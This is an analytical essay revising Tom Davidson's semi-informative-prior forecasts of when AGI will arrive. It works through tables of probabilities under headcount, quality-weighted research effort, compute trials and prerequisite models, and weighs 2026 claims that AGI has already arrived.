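### The probabilities

The first table gives the number of trials for each measure of effort. The calendar-year row converts years into trials at the typical field's rate of 4.23 a year, so it can be compared with the others.

| Measure of effort | Trials, 1956–2026 | Trials, 2026–2036 | Trials, 2026–2050 |
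|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, growing 11% a year | 734 | 105 | 252 |
| Average quality rising 2% a year | 873 | 125 | 299 |
| Growth exponent 0.62 | 455 | 65 | 156 |
| Growth exponent 0.5 | 367 | 52 | 126 |
| Calendar years | 296 | 42 | 102 |
| Elite of fixed size | 427 | 13 | 30 |

The second table shows the probabilities implied by these counts and by the matching counts for a forecast made at the end of 2020. The calculation uses a constant growth rate for each measure except the fixed elite, which doesn't grow.

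| Measure of effort | By 2036, if none by end of 2020 | By 2050, if none by end of 2020 | By 2036, if none by end of 2026 | By 2050, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount, growing 11% a year | 8.0% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| Average quality rising 2% a year | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.5% | 12.3% |
| Growth exponent 0.62 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| Growth exponent 0.5 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 3.1% | 7.2% |
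| Calendar years | 4.2% | 7.6% | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Elite of fixed size | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Moving the forecast from 2020 to 2026 lowers every probability, because six years of trials that were still to come now count as failures. The formula's denominator counts both failed and future trials, so it doesn't change, but the numerator for 2036 shrinks from 16 years of trials to 10. With steady growth, whatever the rate, the probabilities of AGI by 2036 and by 2050 fall to 10/16 and 24/30 of their earlier values, respectively.

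Davidson makes a similar adjustment for readers who think the AI systems of 2020 were too weak for AGI to arrive within five years. If nobody builds AGI by 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. The headcount version alone would fall only to 5.5%. His overall estimate probably falls further because it includes compute versions with a late start date, and these put more of their probability in the early 2020s.

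If average quality rises by 2% a year, the field completes 12.5 trials a year instead of 10.5, or 19% more. The probability by 2036 rises by only about a tenth, because the higher quality also adds 139 failed trials. Under steady growth, the 2036 probability can now be at most 10/80, or 12.5%, down from 20% at the end of 2020. Even 2% is generous, because it implies that the average researcher of 2026 is four times as good as the average researcher of 1956.

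With an elite of fixed size, the probability of AGI by 2036 is low because only 13 trials remain before then. The elite's starting stock of work hardly changes this probability. If the elite had done ten years of work by the end of 1956, the elapsed trials would fall from 427 to 209 and the future ones from 13 to 12, but the probability would still be 0.8%.

All of these probabilities are well below 50%. For a forecaster who uses headcount, the probability of AGI would reach 50% only after another 1,999 trials from the end of 2026, which would take 191 years if the field grew 11% a year. No field can grow that fast for that long. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several kinds of trial, reaches 20% by 2100. Epoch AI puts the same estimate at about 11% by 2050, with a median date after 2100.

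### If AI does some of the research

The weighted rows change the number of trials in both past and future years. Research by AI systems adds trials almost entirely in future years, so each added trial has a larger effect on the probability of AGI.

If AI gradually multiplies the field's yearly effort by ten between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, while headcount keeps growing by 11% a year, the decade contains 227 trials instead of 105. The number of past failures stays at 734. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 227/(1,265 + 734 + 227), or 10.2%, about twice the headcount figure. With a growth exponent of 0.5 for the human researchers, the probability is 7.8%, compared with 3.1% without the AI multiplier.

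Limits on AI's contribution lower the probability. It is 6.5% if a shortage of computing power reduces the tenfold increase to 2.2-fold, and 7.3% if duplicated work reduces it to 3.2-fold. With both limits it is 5.7%, not much more than with people alone.

A hundredfold increase in research effort by 2036 would give a 16.7% probability of AGI by that year. This exceeds the 12.5% limit for steady growth because the increase comes after the failures. The probability is still small for so much research because the 1,265 virtual failures and the 734 real ones remain in the sum.

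### Where weighting gives the calendar-year answer

Weighting by quality can cancel the whole increase, from 4.2% to 8%, that Davidson got by counting researcher-years instead of calendar years. It does so when weighted effort in AI grows at the same rate as effort in a typical field:

b × ln(1.11) = ln(1.043)

where b is the growth exponent. The solution is 0.0421/0.1044, or about 0.40. At that exponent AI research gets through 4.23 trials a year, the same as a typical field. Every term in the formula is then a number of years multiplied by 4.23, which cancels and leaves the calendar-year result of 4.2%.

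A forecaster with an exponent of 0.40 could therefore forget about researchers and count years. With a lower exponent, she would think AGI less likely than the calendar-year version suggests. (This assumes that she leaves the comparison fields' 4.3% unweighted.)

The break-even exponent is 0.49 if AI research headcount has grown by 9% a year, as the OECD's count of publications since 1980 suggests, and 0.34 if it has grown by 13%. If headcount had grown by only 3% a year, slower than in the typical field, even unweighted researcher-years would give a lower probability than calendar years.

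A growth exponent of 0.40 requires average quality to fall by 6% a year, which would leave the average AI researcher in 2026 with 1.3% of the quality of the average in 1956. An exponent of 0.5 requires a fall of 5.1% a year, which would leave 2.6%, so one researcher of 1956 would count for as much as about 39 of today's. Falls this large are hard to believe, even though the field's founders included Shannon and McCarthy. If quality has instead fallen by 1.2% a year, the rate that Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply for all US research, today's average researcher has 43% of the quality of the average in 1956 and the growth exponent is 0.88. The probability of AGI by 2036, assessed at the end of 2026, is then 4.6%, close to the 5.0% for headcount.

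The 0.5 row is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a middle estimate. A value of 0.5 could still describe a shorter period, such as a few years of very fast hiring, but the table applies it to the whole history of the field.

### If growth slows after 2036

The 2050 figures are less reliable than the 2036 figures because they assume that headcount keeps growing by 11% a year from 2036 to 2050. Davidson's scenarios for 2100 instead let growth slow to 4.3% after 2036.

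The effect depends on how quickly a slowdown in hiring reduces the number of trials. If the cumulative total grows 11% a year throughout, there are 147 trials from 2036 to 2050. If that growth dropped to 4.3% as soon as hiring slowed, there would be only 59. The headcount-based probability of AGI by 2050 would then fall from 14.0% to 10.5% for a forecast made at the end of 2020, and from 11.2% to 7.6% for one made at the end of 2026.

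This overstates the loss, because the cumulative total keeps growing faster than 4.3% for many years after hiring slows. With that faster growth included, the 14 years contain 110 trials, and the probabilities are 12.6% and 9.7%.

| Assumption about growth after 2036 | By 2050, if none by end of 2020 | By 2050, if none by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount keeps growing 11% a year | 14.0% | 11.2% |
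| Headcount slows to 4.3% | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| Cumulative total slows to 4.3% at once | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Growth exponent 0.5, headcount keeps growing 11% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Growth exponent 0.5, headcount slows to 4.3% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the slowdown narrows the gap between the two measures' probabilities of AGI by 2050 from 4.0 to 3.2 percentage points.

If AI multiplies effort tenfold by 2036 and then adds nothing more, while headcount growth slows to 4%, the forecaster counts 419 trials between 2026 and 2050. The probability of AGI by 2050 is then 17.3%.

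### If the forecaster is unsure which measure is right

A forecaster who can't choose between headcount and quality-weighted effort can use both and give each a weight. Davidson argues that she must then change those weights as time passes without AGI, because if she keeps them fixed she can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gives equal weight to headcount and to weighted effort with an exponent of 0.5. Headcount implies a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, and weighted effort implies 22%. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the weight on headcount falls from 50% to 45%, because headcount implied a higher chance that it would. Her combined probability at the end of 2026 is 4.0% for AGI by 2036 and 9.0% for AGI by 2050. These are almost the same as the simple averages of the two measures' probabilities, so seventy years without AGI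 are only weak evidence about which measure is better.

She may also think AGI could be impossible. If she gave that a 20% chance in 1956, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 5.0% to 3.6% with headcount, and from 3.1% to 2.4% with weighted effort. The gap between the two measures narrows because there are more failures under headcount, and each failure makes impossibility a little more plausible. Davidson finds a similar drop for headcount in 2020, when a 20% starting chance of impossibility lowers his estimate from 7.9% to 5.7%.

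### Has AGI already arrived?

All of these figures are priors rather than forecasts, since the formula does not account for what current AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from matching people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. By late 2026 the same omission could easily make them too low.

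The end-2026 columns also assume that AGI has not arrived, but some prominent people say it has. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines two such statements, made in September after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

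The evidence for Astra includes its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with software that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. These scores are impressive, but the benchmark covers a small part of what Davidson means by "virtually any cognitive task", and it does not show that Astra costs no more than a person.

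Others disputed the claim. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported responses from Australian specialists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points to a problem with the term itself, whose meaning has shifted since it appeared only in technical papers.

Ethan Mollick's judgment is the most useful for Davidson's purposes because he states his definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He excludes most actual jobs, since computer work is only one part of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 wrote six games for an undocumented miniature keyboard from a single prompt, and it planned a business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick still concludes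 that it is "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Davidson's definition is stricter, since it covers virtually any cognitive task, compares the system with any human and limits cost, so a system that falls just short of Mollick's standard also falls short of Davidson's.

The argument continued into late November. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Part of LeCun's case concerns robots, and Davidson's definition of AGI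 doesn't cover physical skills. It is less clear whether the definition covers driving, since Davidson mentions it among the jobs that AGI would automate under one possible definition.

The evidence favours those who doubt that AGI has arrived on Davidson's definition, which requires software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. OpenAI's agents needed human help with over half of their longer successful research tasks.

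The end-2026 columns don't apply if a forecaster concludes that AGI arrived between 2020 and 2026. At the end of 2020, headcount implied a 3.1% chance of AGI in those six years, and weighted effort with an exponent of 0.5 implied 1.9%, so AGI's arrival would favour headcount by about 1.6 to 1. It would be much stronger evidence against the first-trial probability of 1/300, because both measures made AGI that soon very unlikely.

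## Should the comparison fields be weighted too?

Weighting AI researchers by quality lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 5.0% if weighted effort grows half as fast as headcount. That calculation leaves every other research field unweighted. If the forecaster gives the comparison fields the same growth exponent of 0.5, the probability goes back to 8.0%.

The comparison fields affect the forecast through the virtual failures, which Davidson converts from 299 calendar years at the typical field's 4.23 trials a year. If weighted effort in a typical field grows half as fast, it completes only 2.12 trials a year, and the 299 years become 633 virtual failures instead of 1,265. AI's past failures fall from 671 to 336 and its future trials from 168 to 84, so the formula gives

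84 / (633 + 336 + 84) = 8.0%

Every term has halved, so the answer stays the same. Dividing each term by the typical field's trials per year shows why:

probability = 16r / (299 + 64r + 16r)

The ratio r is the number of trials AI completes in a year divided by the number a typical field completes. Davidson's growth rates of 11% and 4.3% give r = 10.49/4.23 = 2.48. The forecast depends on the two growth rates only through r, and a growth exponent shared by both fields cancels out of r.

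Davidson leaves duplicated work out of his equation for the same reason. The growth exponent appears in the same place in Jones's equation as the exponent for duplication, so his argument also applies to falling quality, as long as the exponent is the same in AI as elsewhere.

That condition could easily fail. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, starts its estimate for software research from a power of about 0.4, which comes from a study of the chess program Stockfish. If AI's power were 0.4 and a typical field's were 0.6, r would be 1.65 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.1%.

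The cancellation is also exact only when growth is steady. Suppose AI headcount grew by 8.5% a year until 2012, by 30% a year until 2020 and by 11% a year afterwards. Headcount then gives a 10.9% probability of AGI by 2036. Applying an exponent of 0.5 to both AI and the comparison fields gives 10.4%, and applying it to AI alone gives 6.4%.

### Has AI lost more quality than other fields?

The argument for weighting only AI is that the field has recruited unusually fast. A field growing at 11% a year grows about 800-fold in 64 years, while one growing at 4.3% grows 15-fold, so AI has presumably had to recruit much further down the range of ability.

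But a shared exponent already allows for this. With an exponent of 0.5, average quality falls by 5.1% a year in AI and 2.1% in a typical field, and r is still 2.48. To justify the 5.0% figure, a forecaster must believe that a typical field can grow by 4.3% a year without any loss of quality, while AI loses half its growth.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. If the pool of potential researchers grows over time, a slow-growing field can nearly keep pace with it, while a fast-growing one has to recruit less able people. Suppose each field takes the best people first from a pool that grows by 2% a year, and ability has a Pareto index of 2. Weighted effort then grows by 6.4% a year in AI and by 3.1% in a typical field. The ratio falls to 2.01 and the probability to 7.0%, so AI's faster recruitment lowers the probability by one percentage point instead of three.

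One argument for weighting both AI and the comparison fields is that they all recruit from the same population. Another is that Davidson based his first-trial probability of 1/300 partly on how long earlier technologies took to complete. If the fields behind them hired weaker people as they grew, those times already include the resulting delay. Lowering AI's trial count for the same reason, without adjusting the comparison fields, would count an ordinary loss of quality twice.

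Weighting both AI and the comparison fields by quality can even raise the probability. The 4.3% rate describes all US research, which, unlike AI, cannot expand by taking people from other research fields. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply a 1.2% yearly fall in research quality for the whole country. If quality fell that fast in both AI and the comparison fields, weighted effort would grow by 9.7% a year in AI and 3.0% in the others. The same yearly loss takes a larger share of the slower growth, so r would rise to 3.07 and the probability to 9.0%.

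At the other extreme, ordinary researchers might hardly matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the possibility that even a vast number of mediocre researchers could not replace one genius. If only geniuses counted, and no field increased its number of them, effort in AI would grow exactly as fast as in a typical field. Under Davidson's principle, a typical field should get the calendar-year forecast, so the probability would be 4.2%.

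| Assumption about quality | Ratio r | AGI by 2036, if none by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 2.48 | 8.0% |
| Exponent 0.5 for AI only | 1.24 | 5.0% |
| Exponent 0.5 for AI and comparison fields | 2.48 | 8.0% |
| Both recruit best first from a pool growing 2% a year | 2.01 | 7.0% |
| Quality falls 1.2% a year in both | 3.07 | 9.0% |
| Only a fixed number of geniuses counts in any field | 1 | 4.2% |

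Weighting both AI and the comparison fields is the better default, because nobody has shown that researcher quality holds steady in typical fields as they grow. To justify a figure near 5.0%, a forecaster needs evidence about other fields as well as AI.

### Papers on one side, wages on the other

Even the unweighted forecast compares two growth rates that measure different things and cover different countries and years. The 4.3% rate is the growth in Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the wage-adjusted number of US researchers, and the 11% rate comes from a worldwide count of AI papers.

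A consistent comparison would use the same measure for AI and the comparison fields. Papers are the easiest measure to use, because the AI Index figures that Davidson relies on imply growth of 11.4% a year for AI papers and about 5.4% a year for all peer-reviewed papers. This gives a ratio of 2.05 and a 7.1% probability of AGI by 2036. If researchers in every field now publish more papers each, that inflates both growth rates, and much of the error cancels.

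Headcount gives a higher probability. Ekerdt and Wu's count of US researchers grew by 3.2% a year between 1960 and 2017. If the AI field had ten researchers in 1956, its headcount grew by 13% a year and the probability is 10.2%. If it had a hundred, its headcount grew by 9% a year and the probability is 8.5%. However, this compares AI researchers worldwide with US researchers, and research has probably expanded faster outside the United States.

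The closest match to Davidson's 4.3% would be AI research spending divided by wages, but there is no long series of AI research spending. *GATE* gives a recent starting point of 50,000 AI researchers at $100,000 each, or $5 billion a year. (The model's default is $10 billion, twice this amount.) Dividing the $5 billion by the same salary gives 50,000 people again. Starting from ten researchers in 1956, effective researchers would have grown by 13.1% a year to 2025, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be 8.8%. Starting from a hundred, the probability would be 7.3%.

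Those figures omit spending on computers, which Bloom and colleagues' method would include. If salaries are a third of the cost of AI research, as an estimate for leading models suggests, the 50,000 researchers count as 150,000. Growth from ten in 1956 is then 15% a year and the probability is 9.4%. Both figures are probably too high, because most AI researchers do not work on leading models and the earliest AI researchers also needed expensive computers.

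| Measure | AI growth a year | Typical growth a year | AGI by 2036, if none by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's inputs: papers for AI, spending over wages elsewhere | 11% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Papers for both | 11.4% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Headcount for both, 10 AI researchers in 1956 | 13% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| Headcount for both, 100 AI researchers in 1956 | 9% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Spending over wages for both, 10 in 1956 | 13.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% |
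| Spending over wages for both, 100 in 1956 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Spending over wages for both, 10 in 1956, computing included | 15% | 4.3% | 9.4% |

The paper comparison is the most trustworthy of these, since both rates come from the same source and cover the same years and countries. It suggests the mismatch raised Davidson's estimate by about one percentage point. The other comparisons mostly suggest it lowered the estimate, but they depend on a guess about how many people worked on AI in 1956.

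A better spending series would also need to be divided by the right wage. *GATE* assumes that a 10% increase in research spending raises research labour by only about 3.5%. Presumably much of the extra money goes on higher pay. If AI salaries rise faster than other graduates' salaries, dividing AI spending by the average graduate's income counts the difference as additional research.

### What counts as a typical field?

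Davidson says the expected growth rate should ideally be the average growth of the research efforts behind his first-trial probability. He doesn't have that figure, so he uses the national total instead. If AI research had kept a constant share of US research, it would have grown at 4.3%.

His alternative is 8.6%, at the high end of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues report for individual fields. It lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 to 5.1% by raising the virtual failures from 1,265 to 2,479. (Davidson's appendix table for this case carries the heading 4.3% by mistake.)

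This is almost exactly the effect of weighting AI with an exponent of 0.5 and leaving the comparison fields unweighted. Doubling the typical growth rate and halving AI's growth each cut r roughly in half. A forecaster who does both gets a probability of 2.9%.

Bloom and colleagues' work contains other possible growth rates for research effort. The effort needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips rose more than 18-fold after the early 1970s, or about 6.8% a year. For crops, they find that research productivity fell by about 5% a year, which implies that effort grew at a similar rate if yields rose steadily. Growth in total US research effort has also slowed, with a rise of only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, or about 2.7% a year.

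| Expected growth rate | Based on | AGI by 2036, AI unweighted | AGI by 2036, exponent 0.5 for AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | US research, 1980s to 2000s | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| 4.3% | US research since the 1930s | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | Crop yields | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 6.8% | Computer chips | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 8.6% | Fastest-growing fields | 5.1% | 2.9% |

If the forecaster gives the comparison fields an exponent of 0.5 too, the last column becomes identical to the one before it.

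Chip research is arguably a closer match to AGI than the national total is, because a large industry pursued a single technical goal for decades. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research may have become less productive because it expanded so much, and most of the technologies on Davidson's list probably had much smaller industries behind them. An expected growth rate of 5% or 6% would be reasonable, with 8.6% better used as an upper limit. The choice matters about as much as the choice between headcount and weighted effort.

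### The effect on compute trials

Quality weighting also affects one of Davidson's compute-based forecasts, through his exchange rate between compute and research. This rate, which he calls X, is the number of doublings of compute worth one doubling of all the research done so far.

His X is about 5.5, because the compute needed for an image-recognition test halved 5.5 times while cumulative researcher-years, growing by 11% a year, roughly doubled. If weighted effort grew half as fast, the same 5.5 halvings came from only half a doubling of effort, and X rises to between 10 and 11.

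A higher X makes each compute trial less valuable. The 1,265 virtual failures in research steps become 1,265 × X in compute steps. Between 1956 and 2020, compute grew by nearly 18 factors of ten, or about 4,090 trials. If the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million, that adds another 770 trials. With X at 5, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 770/(6,325 + 4,090 + 770), or 6.9% (Davidson's table gives 7.0%). With X at 10, it is 4.4%.

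| Largest training run by 2036 | No weighting (X = 5) | Exponent 0.5 for AI only (X = 10) | Exponent 0.5 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7.0% | 4.4% | 7.0% |
| $100 billion | 13% | 8.1% | 13% |

(The heading of Davidson's second table also gives $100 million, but his text makes clear that the assumption is $100 billion.)

The last column matches the unweighted figures because weighting the comparison fields halves the virtual failures to 633, while weighting AI doubles X, so their product stays the same. Davidson notes that X can compare progress in a typical field with progress in AI. One doubling of research in a typical field should produce as much progress as X doublings of compute in AI. This comparison only makes sense if the forecaster measures research the same way in both.

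X is very uncertain even without quality weighting. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 halvings. If AI research again grew by 11% a year, X would be about 9 and the probabilities would be 4.8% for a $100 million run and 8.7% for a $100 billion one. But if cumulative research quadrupled over that period, X would be 4.7, close to Davidson's value. The result again depends on the number of recent AI researchers, and nobody has a count of them.

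*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes two further problems with estimates of this kind:

- **Growing compute.** Researchers had rapidly increasing computing power during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress may not be due to research effort. If half of the 5.5 halvings came from having more computing power for experiments, X would be about 2.7, and the probability for a $100 million run would be about 9%.
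- **Missing researchers.** A count of AI researchers can leave out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to the same progress. This distorts the estimate unless their numbers grew at the same rate.

The overall effect on Davidson's forecast is small, because this method of setting the compute prior gets only 5% of the starting weight in his combined estimate. Another 25% goes to compute methods based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, which contain no researcher-years, so researcher quality doesn't affect them. In a rough recalculation, using an exponent of 0.5 for AI alone lowers his combined estimate for 2036 by about one percentage point, from 7.5% to 6.5%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the researcher-year version.

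## Is counting research effort a sound way to forecast AGI?

The trial method gives every 1% of extra research the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Critics object that the chance of inventing something changes over time. No amount of effort in ancient Greece would have produced an electric light bulb, because the Greeks had no generators, vacuum pumps or theory of electricity. Humphry Davy made a metal strip glow with a battery in the early 1800s, and inventors then spent decades on lamps that burned out too quickly or cost too much. By the late 1870s a practical bulb was nearly inevitable, so a single constant chance would have been wrong for most of that history.

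Thomas Edison's search for a filament supports assuming a constant chance of success over a few years of work, but it is weak evidence for assuming one over a century. Defenders of the method cite the search because Edison tried thousands of materials, each about as likely to work as the one before. He did this at the end of the light bulb's development, after other people had supplied what he needed.

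A better defence is that Davidson intends his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. A forecaster who knows nothing about electricity can't tell whether she lives in ancient Greece or in 1878, so a constant but unknown chance fairly describes her ignorance. But she does know that nobody finishes a project like AGI in its first three years, and the method gives those years as good a chance as any.

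### Allowing for prerequisites

Davidson accepts that objection, which he also discusses in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed his report. The simplest fix is a later start date. If AGI was out of reach for the first ten years, failures count only from 1966, and the headcount-based probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.0% to 8.4%. He doesn't find this fully satisfactory, because the real chance of AGI would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

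His other fix is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. Each achievement has its own semi-informative prior, and the chance that all are complete by a given year is the product of the separate chances.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance within a typical field's first century. If AGI needs four achievements, each must have a 71% chance within the century, because 0.71⁴ is about 0.25. After ten years each has a 19% chance, so the chance that all four are complete is only 0.14%, compared with 3.2% if AGI needs a single achievement. Requiring four achievements therefore removes most of the implausible early probability.

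To forecast from 2020, she assumes only that at least one achievement is still missing. The table shows this model's results for the three main ways of counting effort. The weighted column uses a growth exponent of 0.5 for AI and leaves the comparison fields unweighted.

| Achievements needed | Calendar years | Headcount | Weighted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
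| 4 | 6.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% |

The probability of AGI by 2036 rises with the number of achievements because the probability for the first century is fixed at 25%, so lowering it in the early decades raises it in the later ones. Weighting by quality lowers the headcount figure by about 38% in every row. The objection to constant chances is therefore a reason to change the forecast, but it barely affects the choice between headcount and weighted effort.

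If researchers must complete the achievements one after another, the chance of AGI stays low for longer and rises further later. Davidson finds that after 20 to 50 years of research, all of these models are within a factor of 2 of the simple one.

Treating the achievements as independent is a strong assumption. Large neural networks trained on text have brought progress in language, programming and planning at the same time, which suggests that the number of independent achievements is small.

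### How much research could AGI need?

The claim that equal percentage increases have equal chances is harder to defend. Under the headcount prior, a forecaster in 1956 would think AGI as likely to take more than 1,265 trials as fewer. Each trial is a 1% increase in total research, so 1,265 of them would multiply the research done by 1956 about 290,000-fold. If the field had done 100 researcher-years by then, the forecaster's median estimate would be 29 million researcher-years.

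By 2020, after 671 failed trials, the median has risen to another 1,936 trials, for a total of more than 18 trillion researcher-years. Everyone now alive would have to do AI research for over two thousand years to reach that total. So the prior puts about half of its probability on amounts of work that no human workforce could ever do. A forecaster who also sets aside 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built is partly counting the same doubt twice.

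A forecaster might reasonably think there is a limit to how much research AGI could require. Suppose she is sure that 10 billion researcher-years, or a hundred million people working for a century, would be enough. If she spreads her probability evenly over each percentage increase in total effort from the 1956 level to that limit, the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 14%. If she reserves 20% of her probability for the limit being wrong, it is 10%. In both cases, each failure makes the next trial more likely to succeed, because fewer trials remain before the limit.

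Davidson says his framework is unsuitable for anyone who believes in such an end-point, but he makes an exception for compute. Spreading 80% of the probability evenly up to the amount of computation performed by all of evolution gives a 15% or 29% chance of AGI, depending on how much companies spend.

He expects that any other reasonable distribution would change his result by less than a factor of 2, provided the forecaster keeps the same view of how hard AGI looked at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow. Using a distribution that isn't updated on failure changes the results by less than that. It raises the calendar-year figure from 4.2% to 5.2% and, by the same calculation, the headcount figure from 8.0% to 12.4%. But he calls the argument "not water-tight" and lists eleven families of distributions that he didn't examine closely, including the log-normal.

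A margin of a factor of 2 is small enough for judging whether AGI by 2036 is worth taking seriously, but too wide for choosing between headcount and weighted effort, since 8.0% is only 1.6 times 5.0%.

### Growth is evidence too

People and money move towards research that works, so a field that suddenly triples in size has probably had some success. Davidson concedes that the trial method does not account for this evidence.

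A hiring boom, taken as evidence about when AGI will arrive, could change the forecast as much as quality-weighting does. If a boom is twice as likely when AGI is coming by 2036 as when it isn't, seeing one doubles the odds of AGI by that year. The headcount probability rises from 8.0% to 14.8%, and the quality-weighted one from 5.0% to 9.5%.

No one knows whether a ratio of two is right. In the 1980s companies hired eagerly to build expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists, and the boom ended without bringing AGI visibly closer. Investors pay for useful products, and a product can be useful long before it can do every job. In the compute version, Davidson regards a $100 billion training run as plausible only if earlier systems have shown economic promise, but he doesn't let that promise raise the chance that a given trial succeeds.

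Counting research effort has one clear advantage over counting calendar years, which is that it adds almost no trials for a project people have abandoned. Counting years would add a new trial every year for finding the philosopher's stone, although hardly anyone is looking for it. Davidson makes this point in reply to the worry that his method would give too much probability to absurd events.

### Would a better measure of quality help?

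Weighted effort is closer than headcount to what produces discoveries, but it is harder to measure. Davidson faced the same tradeoff when he weighted the years before 1956. He tried technological progress, population and economic growth, and noted that population was the most reliably measured of the three but the least relevant. All three gave about a 3% probability of AGI by 2036, so he could leave the choice to the reader.

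Quality weights for AI researchers don't agree well. If headcount has grown 9% to 13% a year, the unweighted probability is 7.1% to 8.7%. Adding a growth exponent for AI of 0.5 to 1 widens that range to 4.3% to 8.7%.

A wider range may reflect the uncertainty better, but a forecaster who picks one exponent can easily do worse than if she had ignored quality. Suppose the average AI researcher has become 1.2% less able each year, the rate that Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply for US research as a whole. The correct probability, with other fields unweighted, is then 7.4%. Headcount gives a figure 0.6 points too high, while an exponent of 0.5 gives one 2.4 points too low. Weighting AI researchers by quality helps only if her estimate of the exponent is closer to the truth than 1, the value that headcount assumes, and present evidence doesn't guarantee that.

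One of Davidson's academic reviewers had a more general worry about adding inputs. Davidson seemed to find more factors the longer he thought about the problem, first calendar years, then researcher-years, then compute, and the reviewer thought ten clever people in a room would find others. Researcher quality is one example. The reviewer also named events that counting effort could not predict, such as a government turning hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. He called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions.

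The same reviewer would rather keep a set of weighted forecasts than blend them into one number, because the blend hides how unsure the forecaster is. Davidson's reply includes an example in which keeping them separate changes a decision. Someone holds five equally weighted forecasts, with AGI far away in four and near in one. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 0.6, so a person who maximises expected value doesn't invest. A person who minimises her largest possible regret does, because investing could turn out worse than not investing by at most 1, while not investing could turn out worse by 2.

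The economist Robin Hanson also reviewed the report. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by complaining that in a less than ideal mathematical paper, the key assumptions are scattered through the text, so readers have to dig for them. This complaint applies fairly to the researcher-year forecast. Davidson states the claim about equal percentage increases in the main text, proves what follows from it in an appendix, and explains in a footnote why duplicated work makes no difference.

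### Models with a place for research judgement

Newer forecasting models treat the quality of research more directly. The most developed is the AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It separates coding skill, which determines how quickly a project can run its experiments, from "research taste", which determines what experiments it chooses and how much it learns from them.

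The distinction between researcher numbers and quality matters when computing power is scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month. Doubling the number of equally good researchers would not let it run more, but researchers who chose experiments twice as well would double what it learns. The two changes count equally in the trial method because weighted effort is headcount multiplied by average quality.

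The model measures AI systems against the differences between human researchers. An AI system counts as a superhuman AI researcher when its taste matches that of the best human. It counts as superintelligent at research when its lead over the best researcher in its project is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher learns three times as much from an experiment as the median one, then on a simple additive scale the superintelligent system must learn seven times as much as the median. If the best learns only 1.5 times as much, the system needs to learn 2.5 times as much. The gap between the best and median researchers therefore determines the threshold for superintelligence in this model, whereas it cancels out of a trial count.

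The model also covers what happens after AI systems take over the research. Progress can then become self-reinforcing through taste alone, without extra computing power, if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

The model's evidence on quality is thin. Its creators say that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Their median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032 mainly because they changed how they modelled the automation of research, and less because of new evidence. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model very much on when automation will come, and he trusts it even less on how fast progress will be afterward.

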